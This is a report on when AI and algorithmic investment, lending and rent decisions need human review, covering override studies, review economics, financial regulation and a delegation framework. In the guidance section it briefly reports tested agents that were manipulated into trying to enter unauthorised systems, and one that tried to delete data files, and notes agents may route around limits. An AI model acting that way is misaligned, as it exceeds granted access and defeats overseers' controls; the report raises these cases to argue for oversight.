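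A weak model can look excellent if it has memorized even some of the test outcomes. Suppose a model can correctly predict whether a share will rise or fall 52% of the time, but has memorized the outcome in a fifth of the test cases. It would score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 52%, or 61.6%. A fund that buys the model because of that score will get 52% accuracy in live trading, and trading costs may cancel out the model's whole advantage over chance.

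Telling a language model to ignore later events doesn't reliably stop it from using them. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that a model could recall past economic figures even when they instructed it to use only earlier information. Removing company names doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a model can often identify a company from the remaining details. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only on events after the model's training ended, or by using a model trained only on text from before the test period.

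Tests on new events take time. A researcher needs about 2,500 independent trades to distinguish a 52% success rate from the 50% expected by chance with reasonable confidence. At ten trades a day, that takes a year of trading, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

Short live contests can't settle whether human review improves investment decisions. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. When the contest ended a little over two weeks later, two had made money and four had lost money, some of them more than half. This showed that the models could lose money quickly, but one short run each was too little to show which was the best investor. The contest also had no group of human traders working under the same rules, and no group in which people reviewed the models' trades.

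### What happens when lenders override a model

Lending offers better evidence on human review, because lenders record both the model's advice and the person's decision, and can eventually tell from most loans which was right.

People did worse than software in the clearest test. An American car-loan company randomly sent half its applications to a program and the rest to its staff. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the staff's results fell sharply while the program's hardly changed. However, the experiment did not test whether staff could improve the program's decisions by reviewing them.

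Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sold goods on credit and relied on a machine-generated score to decide how much credit to give each customer. Half of the companies, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount. Their customers' later payments improved compared with the other group's, but credit risk improved only among private firms with no public accounts or social media. When several suppliers competed for a customer, the companies with the slider took on worse risks and won more sales.

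Human review at a Chinese lender had a small average effect on profit but led to large gains and losses on individual loans. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the company's small-business loans in 2024. Its AI recommended whether to lend and on what terms, then a loan officer met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The officers' changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, compared with the estimated profit from following the AI. But the officers added value in 52% of cases, and the middle half of the results spanned more than six percentage points.

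The AI had advised against 61% of the loans in that sample. The company had brought the officers back partly because its AI, under a legal cap on interest rates, was rejecting too many applicants. The sample also contains only approved loans, so it omits any losses the officers prevented by rejecting applicants the AI had accepted. The officers' true value could therefore be somewhat higher than the average.

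Incentives mattered a good deal. The officers did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. Zillow's managers, who reportedly raised the model's offers to catch up with a rival, also seem to have used their discretion for a purpose other than correcting the model.

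Some studies are more favourable to review. *Second Opinions* studied LendingClub, an online lender that selected some borrowers at random for human checks. Reviewers raised interest rates for some borrowers who looked identical to others in the data, and these increases predicted default beyond the algorithm's own estimate. This suggests the reviewers noticed risk that the algorithm had missed, but it doesn't show that the review covered its cost.

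In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 German bankers rated personal loans before and after seeing an AI's assessment of the risk. Their final advice differed from the AI's in 30% of cases but was only three percentage points less accurate, a gap that could be due to chance. Of ten loans later shown to customers, the AI alone and the bankers with AI each judged seven correctly. They disagreed about two, so the bankers must have corrected one of the AI's mistakes and introduced one of their own.

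The quality of overrides also depends on who makes them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges setting bail did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random choices. Bail differs greatly from investment, but the reviewers at a firm could vary in a similar way. A firm that looks only at their average performance may abolish a review that a few people do well, or keep one that most do badly.

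### Trusting a system too much or too little

Automation bias makes reviewers miss errors, and a more accurate system can worsen the bias. If a system is nearly always right, careful checking rarely finds an error, and people stop doing it. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed 44 job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and made worse selections than those with poorer AI. An investment firm that upgrades its model without changing the review could similarly get less from its reviewers.

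Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated this in 2015. In most of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. Some first saw a statistical model's results, including its mistakes. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

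Suppose a valuation model is typically wrong by 4% and a firm's own valuers by 6%. The model then overvalues a converted church by 30%, and the embarrassed committee goes back to using valuers for everything. The firm avoids repeating that mistake, but its typical error rises from 4% to 6%.

Dietvorst and his co-authors later found a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. When the model predicted a student's percentile on a test, being allowed to change the forecast by two points made a difference. A property company might likewise let managers change a recommended rent by 1% without approval. The changes might not improve the rents, but they could do little harm and might stop managers from ignoring the software.

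Professionals can also use a system but give its predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar (2023) gave 227 radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays and measured how much the radiologists underweighted them.

Customers in the German experiment also followed advice more closely when they knew a banker had helped to produce it, particularly for risky loans. Labelling the same advice as purely human had much the same effect. Yang and colleagues attribute this mostly to emotional trust, because they found no evidence that customers expected the advice to be more accurate. Following the advice more closely helped these customers because the advice was useful, but it would have increased the harm if the advice had been bad.

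### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

Showing reviewers an explanation or confidence score with each recommendation seems to do little, on average, to improve review, though many firms hope it will. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

Some forms of human review can improve decisions even if review doesn't help on average. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan officers could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. In an interview in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that seeing the factors hardly changed how often officers disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more selective. They did best when they overrode recommendations that seemed inconsistent with the listed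 factors, such as advice to refuse a borrower whose factors were mostly good. The review reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

Explanations help in this way only if they describe what the model used, and a language model's written rationale may not do that. Explanations can also be too persuasive. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people adjusted their decisions too far towards an AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations.

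A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations marked "90% confident" turn out to be right. Reviewers could then spend their time on the ones marked 60%, though they would still miss any errors the system makes with high confidence.

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation has better support. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other designs that forced people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But participants liked them less, and a busy investment team might soon find ways around them.

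The German bankers also recorded their own view first, but since all of them did, the experiment can't show whether it helped. The practice is still useful because the firm can later compare the reviewer's initial valuation, the model's valuation and the reviewer's final one with the sale price.

### What one review is worth

A firm can estimate the value of review from a few figures. Suppose a system's recommendations are wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of these errors, saving $50,000 each time. They also reject 10% of the good recommendations, which costs $8,000 each time, and every review costs $100 in staff time and delay.

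The value of one review is

V = *e* × *d* × S − (1 − *e*) × *r* × L − *c*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, S is the saving from each catch, *r* is the share of good recommendations they reject, L is the loss from each such rejection, and *c* is the cost of the review. The catches are worth 0.05 × 0.40 × $50,000, or $1,000 per decision. The wrong rejections cost 0.95 × 0.10 × $8,000, or $760. After the $100 cost, review gains $140.

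| Case | Value of catches | Cost of wrong rejections | Net value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1,000 | $760 | +$140 |
| Reviewers catch only 20% of errors | $500 | $760 | −$360 |
| Reviewers reject only 5% of good recommendations | $1,000 | $380 | +$520 |
| The system is wrong in only 2% of cases | $400 | $784 | −$484 |

With the other figures unchanged, reviewers have to catch at least 34.4% of errors for the review to be worthwhile. The threshold is higher for more accurate systems, because they leave reviewers fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations to wrongly change.

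Reviewers can be worth paying even when most of their rejections are wrong. In the original case, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are errors, and the reviewers catch 20 of them. They also reject 95 of the 950 good recommendations. Only 20 of their 115 rejections, or 17%, are right, but each of those saves more than six times what a wrong one costs. The value of a review therefore depends on the size of the mistakes as well as how often overrides are mistaken.

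The hardest figure to obtain is the share of errors that reviewers catch. A firm in this position would expect 20 errors in 400 reviews. If reviewers caught eight of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to over 60%, so the firm couldn't tell whether it was losing $360 or gaining $140 per review. It might also never learn about some of the errors that everyone missed.

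Very rare, large losses make the estimate even less certain. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 would lose $20 million, and reviewers would catch 40% of these. That adds $800 to the value of each review, far more than the original $140. Yet a firm could review recommendations for years without seeing such a case, and conclude that the reviews were a waste of money.

### Four hundred recommendations a day

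Reviewing 400 recommendations at five minutes each takes a little over 33 hours. One person working eight hours without a break can review 96, so the firm needs five reviewers. Half-hour conversations about all 400, like the Chinese loan officers' meetings, would take 200 hours.

Suppose one reviewer has to finish all 400 recommendations in a day, and the rush cuts the share of errors she catches from 40% to 20%. A gain of $56,000 a day then becomes a loss of $144,000. Even if her time cost nothing, the firm would lose $260 on each recommendation, because she would still reject good ones.

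Reviewing fewer recommendations can be worth more. If the firm can pick out the 80 riskiest, and these contain 60% of the errors, the error rate among them is 15%. Each five-minute review then gains $2,220, or about $178,000 over the day. That is three times the gain from properly reviewing all 400, and it takes under seven hours. The result depends on a good way to pick out the risky cases, which a firm may not have.

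A reviewer with enough time may still lack the attention a case needs. The Chinese officers contributed slightly less to profit during the busiest hours and in the half-hour before dinner. They lost more value on complicated cases, such as those of borrowers who had loans from other institutions or businesses in an industry the officers didn't know. Measures of complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in the officers' results than incentives or private information did.

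Reviewers can also become less able to check decisions over the years if they lose the skill to work without the system. CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025), an opinion post, cites a study in which students with an AI tutor did better at first but struggled once they lost it. The post recommends occasional exercises without AI, such as valuing a company by hand. It is less clear whether experienced investors lose their skills in the same way, but junior staff who have only checked a model's valuations may never learn them.

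### Where people add most

The lending studies suggest that human review helps with only some hard cases. A person has a real advantage when they know an important fact that is missing from the data. But when a case is hard because it involves many known facts, software handles it well, and the car-loan staff did worst on complex applications.

Private information is the best-supported example. The slider helped suppliers when almost nothing was public about a customer. The Chinese officers added more value when their notes recorded facts such as a borrower's family support, the reason for a lawsuit, or a recommendation from an existing client. Fund managers have less freedom to use what they hear, because trading shares on inside information is illegal.

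Anyone who looks can find some of the facts that a model is missing. For example, a forecast of an office's rent may leave out a tram stop that the council has approved outside. To find such facts, a reviewer needs permission to visit the building or make a phone call more than she needs financial talent.

The evidence on rare events is weaker. The share analysts did better than the model on companies near distress and companies in quickly changing industries, which suggests that people cope better with unfamiliar conditions. A person can reason that a new law will close a factory even if no factory in the training data closed for that reason. But she has no experience of such an event either, and may see a crisis where there is none. Her judgement deserves more weight if she can name the fact that makes the case different.

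A firm could therefore ask reviewers to write down any relevant information the system didn't have. This would discourage overrides based only on a feeling, and if the same fact kept appearing, developers could add it to the model. But RealPage allegedly required written reasons and used them to wear down property managers who wanted to charge lower rents. The requirement is fairer if one sentence is enough and the reviewer doesn't have to defend it to her boss the same day.

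## What do laws and supervisors require?

The main financial rules in the United States, the EU and the UK hold firms and their managers responsible for the results of investment decisions and require limits on trading programs. None of them requires a person to approve every investment decision. Laws come closest to requiring human review when a decision affects an individual, such as a tenant or a borrower.

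| What the law demands | Main examples | Whom it protects or binds |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible person | US investment advisers' duties to clients; the UK regime for senior managers | Binds managers and firms |
| A control on the system | EU standards for algorithmic trading; US rules for brokers and home-valuation models | Binds firms that trade or lend |
| A human decision | EU and UK data protection law; the EU AI Act from December 2027 | Protects individuals, not companies |
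| A right to challenge | The same data protection law; US credit-reporting law | Protects individuals, not companies |

Guidance from the Financial Stability Board and national supervisors addresses many of the same issues, but a firm doesn't break the law merely by departing from it.

### Who answers for the system

US investment managers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC divided this duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires managers to give advice in the client's best interest, seek best execution of trades, and monitor the client's investments for as long as the relationship requires. Under the duty of loyalty, managers may not put their own interests first and must disclose conflicts clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. A client can agree to a limited service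 but can't waive the fiduciary duty altogether.

A separate SEC rule requires managers to have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The rule doesn't specify how often anyone must look at a model's recommendations, so a firm mostly learns whether its controls were adequate when something goes wrong, as Two Sigma did.

EU law is more explicit about automation. A firm must assess whether investments suit a client before recommending them or managing the client's portfolio, and using an automated system does not reduce its responsibility for that assessment. For example, if a robo-adviser's questionnaire leads it to put a retired customer's savings into shares that are too risky for them, the firm is still responsible.

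The UK also makes individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, but it has to show that she failed to take the steps that could reasonably have been expected of someone in her position. The regime also covers staff who approve the launch of a trading algorithm, and their firm must certify every year that they are fit for the job.

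A senior manager responsible for a trading system would probably have to show what limits she set, what tests she saw and how she responded to alerts. This is harder with an AI agent whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review of July 2026 considered how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term and whether existing rules would still work. The review could recommend changes but did not alter any manager's duties.

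### What a trading program must have

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. Technical standards called RTS 6 list the controls that firms that trade this way need. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

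| When | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Tests in an environment separate from live trading, and authorisation by a person whom senior management has designated |
| At launch | Preset limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues |
| Before each order | Automatic limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages sent |
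| During trading | Real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | A way to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | A self-assessment, including stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

RTS 6 also requires human approval in some cases. A firm must limit how many times a strategy can run, and when the strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. To send an order that its limits have blocked, the firm must have the risk function verify it and a designated person authorise it. The firm may make such exceptions only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

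The testing requirements apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution. If a model recommends trades and people place them by hand, the firm can skip these tests. The exemption makes sense if those people examine the trades properly. But a firm could avoid the tests by adding a reviewer who approves each recommendation in 36 seconds, and its trades might then be less safe than those of a well-tested program.

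The standards also fit ordinary programs better than AI agents. The designated person has to authorise any substantial update, but a firm that uses a supplier's language model may not know when the model has changed. Even without an update, the agent may have to process a kind of news story that the tests didn't include. An agent that places orders by itself still meets the definition of algorithmic trading, so the firm would have to solve these problems before using it.

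### The US rule for brokers

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule of November 2010 requires similar controls at brokers with access to an exchange. The controls must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or apparent duplication. They must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a hedge fund that trades through the broker can't loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

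The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, an American broker. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with the customer orders coming in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm paid a $12 million penalty.

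Someone at Knight could have caught the mistake before trading started, but only if somebody had been assigned to read those emails. Once trading began, reviewers couldn't have kept up with about 1,500 trades a second. Limiting the size of each order would not have been enough either, because the damage came from the number of orders. The broker needed an automatic limit on its total position, and the rule in substance required one by making the broker set a capital threshold.

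The market access rule protects brokers and exchanges from bad orders, but it doesn't check whether an investment is good for the investor. If a model recommends a terrible share in a sensible quantity at the market price, the order will pass all of the rule's checks.

### Rules on property valuations

Six US agencies adopted a joint rule on automated valuation models in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. It applies to lenders, and to companies that package mortgages into securities, when they use a model to value a borrower's main home. They must have policies and controls designed to:

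- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- protect against manipulation of the data;
- avoid conflicts of interest;
- test a random sample of the valuations;
- comply with laws against discrimination.

The rule doesn't require a person to check each estimate, and it sets no maximum error. A lender could therefore comply while using a model that is typically wrong by 7%, if its policies allow for that. The random testing requirement is useful because a lender that checked only the valuations customers complain about would miss most overvaluations.

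Much of the property business falls outside the rule. It would not have applied to Zillow's offers to buy homes with its own money, and it doesn't cover office buildings. In the EU, property fund managers must have their assets valued at least once a year, and the valuer must be independent of the people managing the portfolio. Independence addresses the incentive to report a flattering figure, but an independent valuer who uses the same model as the manager may still repeat its errors.

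Rent-setting software has no equivalent of RTS 6. A landlord generally doesn't have to test it, cap its daily changes or keep a way to switch it off. RealPage's settlement imposes some limits, but these come from competition law and bind only that company.

### Refusing a tenant or a borrower

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan is a standard example. A firm can make such a decision automatically only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

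A firm can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities say the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The agency may have to comply with Article 22 even though someone at the lender makes the final decision.

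The UK replaced Article 22 with looser rules in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may now make most significant decisions automatically, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Human review is now mainly something an applicant can request after a refusal. This is cheaper for firms, but an applicant who urgently needs a flat may lose it before anyone reviews her case.

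These rights belong to individuals, so a company that rents a shop doesn't have them. They probably don't cover most rents set by software either. For example, a program that raises the asking rent for every two-bedroom flat in a building is making a decision about the flats rather than a particular person, even though a tenant will pay more.

The United States has no general equivalent, but applicants have some rights to information. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who refuses an applicant because of a screening report must tell her which company supplied it. She can get a free copy and dispute errors, which the company generally has to investigate within 30 days. Lenders must also give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. These rights help if the report contains someone else's debts. They would have done little for the SafeRent applicants, who complained that the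 score ignored their housing vouchers, because correcting an individual file would not have fixed a flaw in the score's design.

### Is investment management high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act generally doesn't apply its heaviest duties to automated investment and asset-management decisions. Those duties fall on systems used for purposes that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not choosing securities, trading, managing portfolios, valuing property or setting rents. The same kind of model is therefore high-risk when a bank uses it to score a family's mortgage application, but not when a fund uses it to trade £1 billion of shares. Credit scores for companies aren't listed either. The Act's introductory text mentions housing as one reason for including credit scores, so a tenant-screening score that assesses creditworthiness could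 well be high-risk.

The high-risk categories are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so they aren't based on the amount of money at stake. Other laws already cover trading.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every credit score. They also set no minimum time for a review, so a lender could appoint a well-trained person and still give her too many cases.

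These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For high-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, they start in August 2028. Until the duties apply, European borrowers must rely mostly on the GDPR and consumer-credit law.

### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

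The Financial Stability Board published its final, voluntary *Sound Practices* on 15 October 2026. It had called the draft "a menu" and said it expected more of large, closely connected firms and of systems in critical functions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists 12 practices, four on firm-wide governance and eight on managing individual systems. Practice 10 is about human oversight.

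The draft already recommended that firms match human oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The final version adds that more intensive oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses, as CNA reported. It also tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. In June, the main example of such a trigger was a financial transaction above a certain value, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

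A trigger for human approval based only on an order's value can miss the riskier trade. If an agent must ask before placing any order above £1 million, it needs approval to buy £2 million of a large company's shares, which the fund could resell in minutes. But it could spend £800,000 without approval on a small company whose shares normally trade at £1 million a day, and the fund might take weeks to sell them. A trigger based on risk could apply to any order above 10% of a normal day's trading in the shares. The guidance leaves such choices to the firm, which also decides how risky each system is. A firm that wants fewer interruptions therefore has a reason to rate its systems as low-risk, and only an auditor or a supervisor is likely to object.

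The Board also dropped a suggestion about treating agents as "synthetic employees". According to Khaleej Times, the draft said firms could consider adapting their personnel controls to agents in this way, though later reports describe this as an instruction. In the final text, the Board warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the Board adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts.

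Comparing agents to employees had some practical value, because firms already know how to restrict a new trader's access and give her a small trading limit. But the comparison could also mislead firms. Six months of good behavior gives a manager good reason to trust a trader with more money, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent will do after somebody connects it to another trading venue. An agent also has nothing comparable to a career that it could lose by being dishonest.

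One of the report's case studies shows why the Board was concerned. DIGIT reports that when a large life insurer tested its agents, people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Human approval would help only if the agent couldn't reach those systems without it. But the report doesn't recommend that firms avoid AI, and it warns that not adopting it can make them less competitive and less able to detect cyber threats.

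### Guidance in Hong Kong, the UK and the US

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission expects human review only for higher-risk uses of generative language models. Its November 2024 circular treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk, and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. A firm can still use a model to summarise internal documents without checking each summary. Because the check covers only factual accuracy, a recommendation can pass it and still be a poor investment.

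The circular predates most of the current interest in agents and focuses on the text a model generates. An agent that acts without writing to a client needs a different kind of check. Hong Kong has since introduced a separate "ART" framework for AI in banking, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority focuses on results. Its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice illustrate how firms can meet existing rules and do not create new ones. Some of those existing rules are binding, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm whose customers keep getting unsuitable products would not satisfy the duty, even if a person checked every recommendation.

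The SEC proposed a stricter approach in July 2023 but later abandoned it. The proposed rule on predictive data analytics covered technology that brokers and advisers use to predict or influence investors' behaviour. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. For example, a firm would probably have had to redesign an app that had learned to raise the firm's revenue by sending customers alerts that made them trade more. Critics objected that the definition of covered technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets.

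In June 2025, the SEC withdrew its proposed rule on conflicts of interest, along with 13 other proposals, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. Advisers remain subject to their existing duties and the general ban on fraud. In March 2024, for example, the SEC fined two advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The proposed rule wouldn't have required human review of trades, so its withdrawal changed less for systematic funds than for trading apps.

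### Industry's response

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, welcomed the Financial Stability Board's consultation in its July response (GFMA, 2026). It praised the Board's efforts to promote a consistent approach across countries and said that generative AI and agents could bring significant benefits. JPMorgan Chase said it was "strongly aligned" with the Board's approach.

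Even voluntary guidance can put pressure on firms to comply. Skadden has advised firms to compare their governance with the 12 practices and keep a central inventory of their AI systems. If enough firms do this, a supervisor may start to ask the others why they haven't. A small fund manager could then spend money on documents designed for a global bank.

The Board's draft favoured a technology-neutral approach to risk, but it also warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to intervene quickly. Unlike a rebalancing formula, which can also be wrong, an agent may try another way to reach its target after a limit blocks it. Supervisors therefore have reason to expect extra controls on agents, and the Board strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation.

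A rule can be specific without setting the same numbers for everyone. RTS 6 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a maximum order value, but lets each firm choose the value. Supervisors could likewise require every agent that places orders to have an approval trigger, and let the firm choose the threshold and defend it. An inspector could then easily question a threshold so high that the agent has never reached it.

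## Which decisions can run without human review, and what oversight should remain?

The rules leave most of these choices to firms, so each firm has to decide which of its decisions need human review. It makes more sense to sort decisions by what a wrong recommendation would do once it took effect than by the type of system involved. The same valuation model can help to choose which building to inspect and which to sell, but a needless inspection wastes a morning and a mistaken sale can cost millions.

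### Tests for delegating a decision

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an employee of the software company MongoDB, suggests deciding where to place human checks based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. These criteria are a good start, but they omit some causes of past failures, such as slow feedback and errors shared across many decisions, which the table below adds.

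| Test | Delegating is easier when | A person should stay involved when |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | The worst plausible mistake is small for the fund | One mistake could spoil the year's return |
| Reversibility | The firm can undo the decision cheaply within hours | Undoing it needs somebody else's consent |
| Speed needed | Waiting for a person costs more than her checks would save | A day's delay costs almost nothing |
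| Similarity to past cases | The system has handled thousands like it | The case has few or no precedents |
| Quality of feedback | Results soon show whether the decision was right | The firm learns years later, or never |
| Correlation with other decisions | Mistakes are unrelated and partly cancel out | One wrong input would affect every decision |
| Effect on third parties | Only the investors bear the loss | Somebody could lose a home or a business |

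One bad answer can outweigh six good ones, so adding the answers into a score would be a mistake. Refusing a rental applicant does the landlord very little harm and is like thousands of earlier decisions. But the applicant may have nowhere else to live, and the landlord never finds out if the refusal was wrong.

A decision that must be made too quickly for human review isn't necessarily safe to automate. Suppose an agent can protect a £30 million holding in a small company only by selling within a second of bad news. No person can check the sale in time, and a false headline could trigger a sale that loses the fund a lot of money. The fund would do better to hold less of the company, so that it never needs to sell that fast.

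### Why small decisions need a limit on their total

A hypothetical fund owns 300 buildings and £600 million of shares. Two hundred are blocks of 30 flats each, and the other hundred buildings are offices, shops and warehouses. Each year the fund signs 2,400 new one-year leases on flats, at an average rent of £1,200 a month. If its software sets the rent on an average flat 2% too low, the fund loses £24 a month, or £288 over the lease.

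Suppose 1% of rents are wrong by this amount. The average loss is 24 × £288, or about £6,900 a year. If the mistakes are unrelated, the loss will rarely exceed £10,000. If they all come from one faulty forecast, the average loss and the size of each mistake are the same, but the fund loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £691,200 in the other.

A limit on each rent change controls the £288 effect of a single change but not the £691,200 total. To control the total, the fund needs a limit on the combined effect of all changes over a week or a month. That limit should cover every system that can act on the same asset. If three agents may each put 2% of the portfolio into one company, the fund could end up with 6% in it without any agent breaking its limit.

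### Sorting the fund's decisions

The figures below are illustrative, and a real fund would set them from its own records.

| Decision | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the shares | The program | £6 million of trades a day; each order at most 5% of a normal day's trading in that share |
| Repairs | The program, with sampling | £500 a job and £12,000 a day; gas, fire and electrical faults go straight to a person |
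| Rents on empty flats | The program, with sampling | 2% a month for each flat; a stop if the average change across all flats exceeds 1% |
| Rents for existing tenants | The program, up to an approval trigger | A person approves any rise above 3% and any refusal to renew |
| Distress alerts | The program orders an inspection | A person approves anything that changes a tenant's terms |
| Refinancing | The program collects offers; a manager approves | The committee decides on loans above £10 million |
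| Sales | The committee | A surveyor who has not seen the model's figure values the building |

Rebalancing needs the least review because it follows a predictable rule that the committee has already approved, and reversing £6 million of mistaken trades at a price 0.1% worse costs only £6,000 plus fees. The fund could wait a day for human approval at little cost, but requiring it could do harm, because a manager who has to approve purchases after a crash may lose her nerve and abandon the plan.

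Repairs are numerous and cheap. The fund normally spends £6,000 a day on 40 jobs at £150 each, so a daily limit of £12,000 would stop a contractor's software from billing for hundreds of nonexistent leaks. Once spending reaches the limit, the program should pass further jobs to a person, since a cold night can cause 100 real burst pipes. Staff should mainly sample the requests that the program closed or postponed, because a wrongly closed request may leave no trace in the accounts, while an unnecessary repair produces a bill.

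Rents on empty flats get quick feedback, because an overpriced flat stays empty. They fail the correlation test, so the fund also limits the average change. The fund signs about 200 leases a month, so an error of 2% that staff catch within a month costs at most £57,600. Existing tenants can't refuse a rent as easily as people browsing advertisements, because moving out is expensive and disruptive. A person therefore reviews any large rise for an existing tenant, even though the fund has the same amount of money at stake.

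At the error rates used earlier for the 1,000 buildings, the fund would get about 34 distress alerts a year, most of them false. An inspection does little harm if the alert is wrong, so the program can order one without human approval. It needs approval to press a tenant for early payment or put the building up for sale. If ten alerts arrive in a month instead of the usual three, the program should notify the committee, because either the data are wrong or a downturn has started.

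Refinancing is slow enough for a person to review, and mistakes are expensive. On a £7 million loan, an interest rate one percentage point too high costs £70,000 a year, or £350,000 over five years, and lenders often charge for early repayment. If the fund has 120 such five-year loans, 24 fall due each year, so a manager has about two a month to consider. If she doesn't answer within a week, the request should go to a second person, because the loan falls due whether or not she approves a new one.

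Sales fail almost every test for running without human review. The sums are large, the buyer has no duty to sell the building back, few past sales are comparable, and the fund may never learn what it would have earned by waiting. The committee should also review buildings that the model recommends keeping, because nobody else does. At 60 a year, it would review each of the 300 buildings once every five years.

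### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A hard limit should run in a separate program that the trading system can't change. Knight Capital, whose penalty the last section described, shows what can happen without such a limit. According to the SEC's order, the trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to track when the full order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

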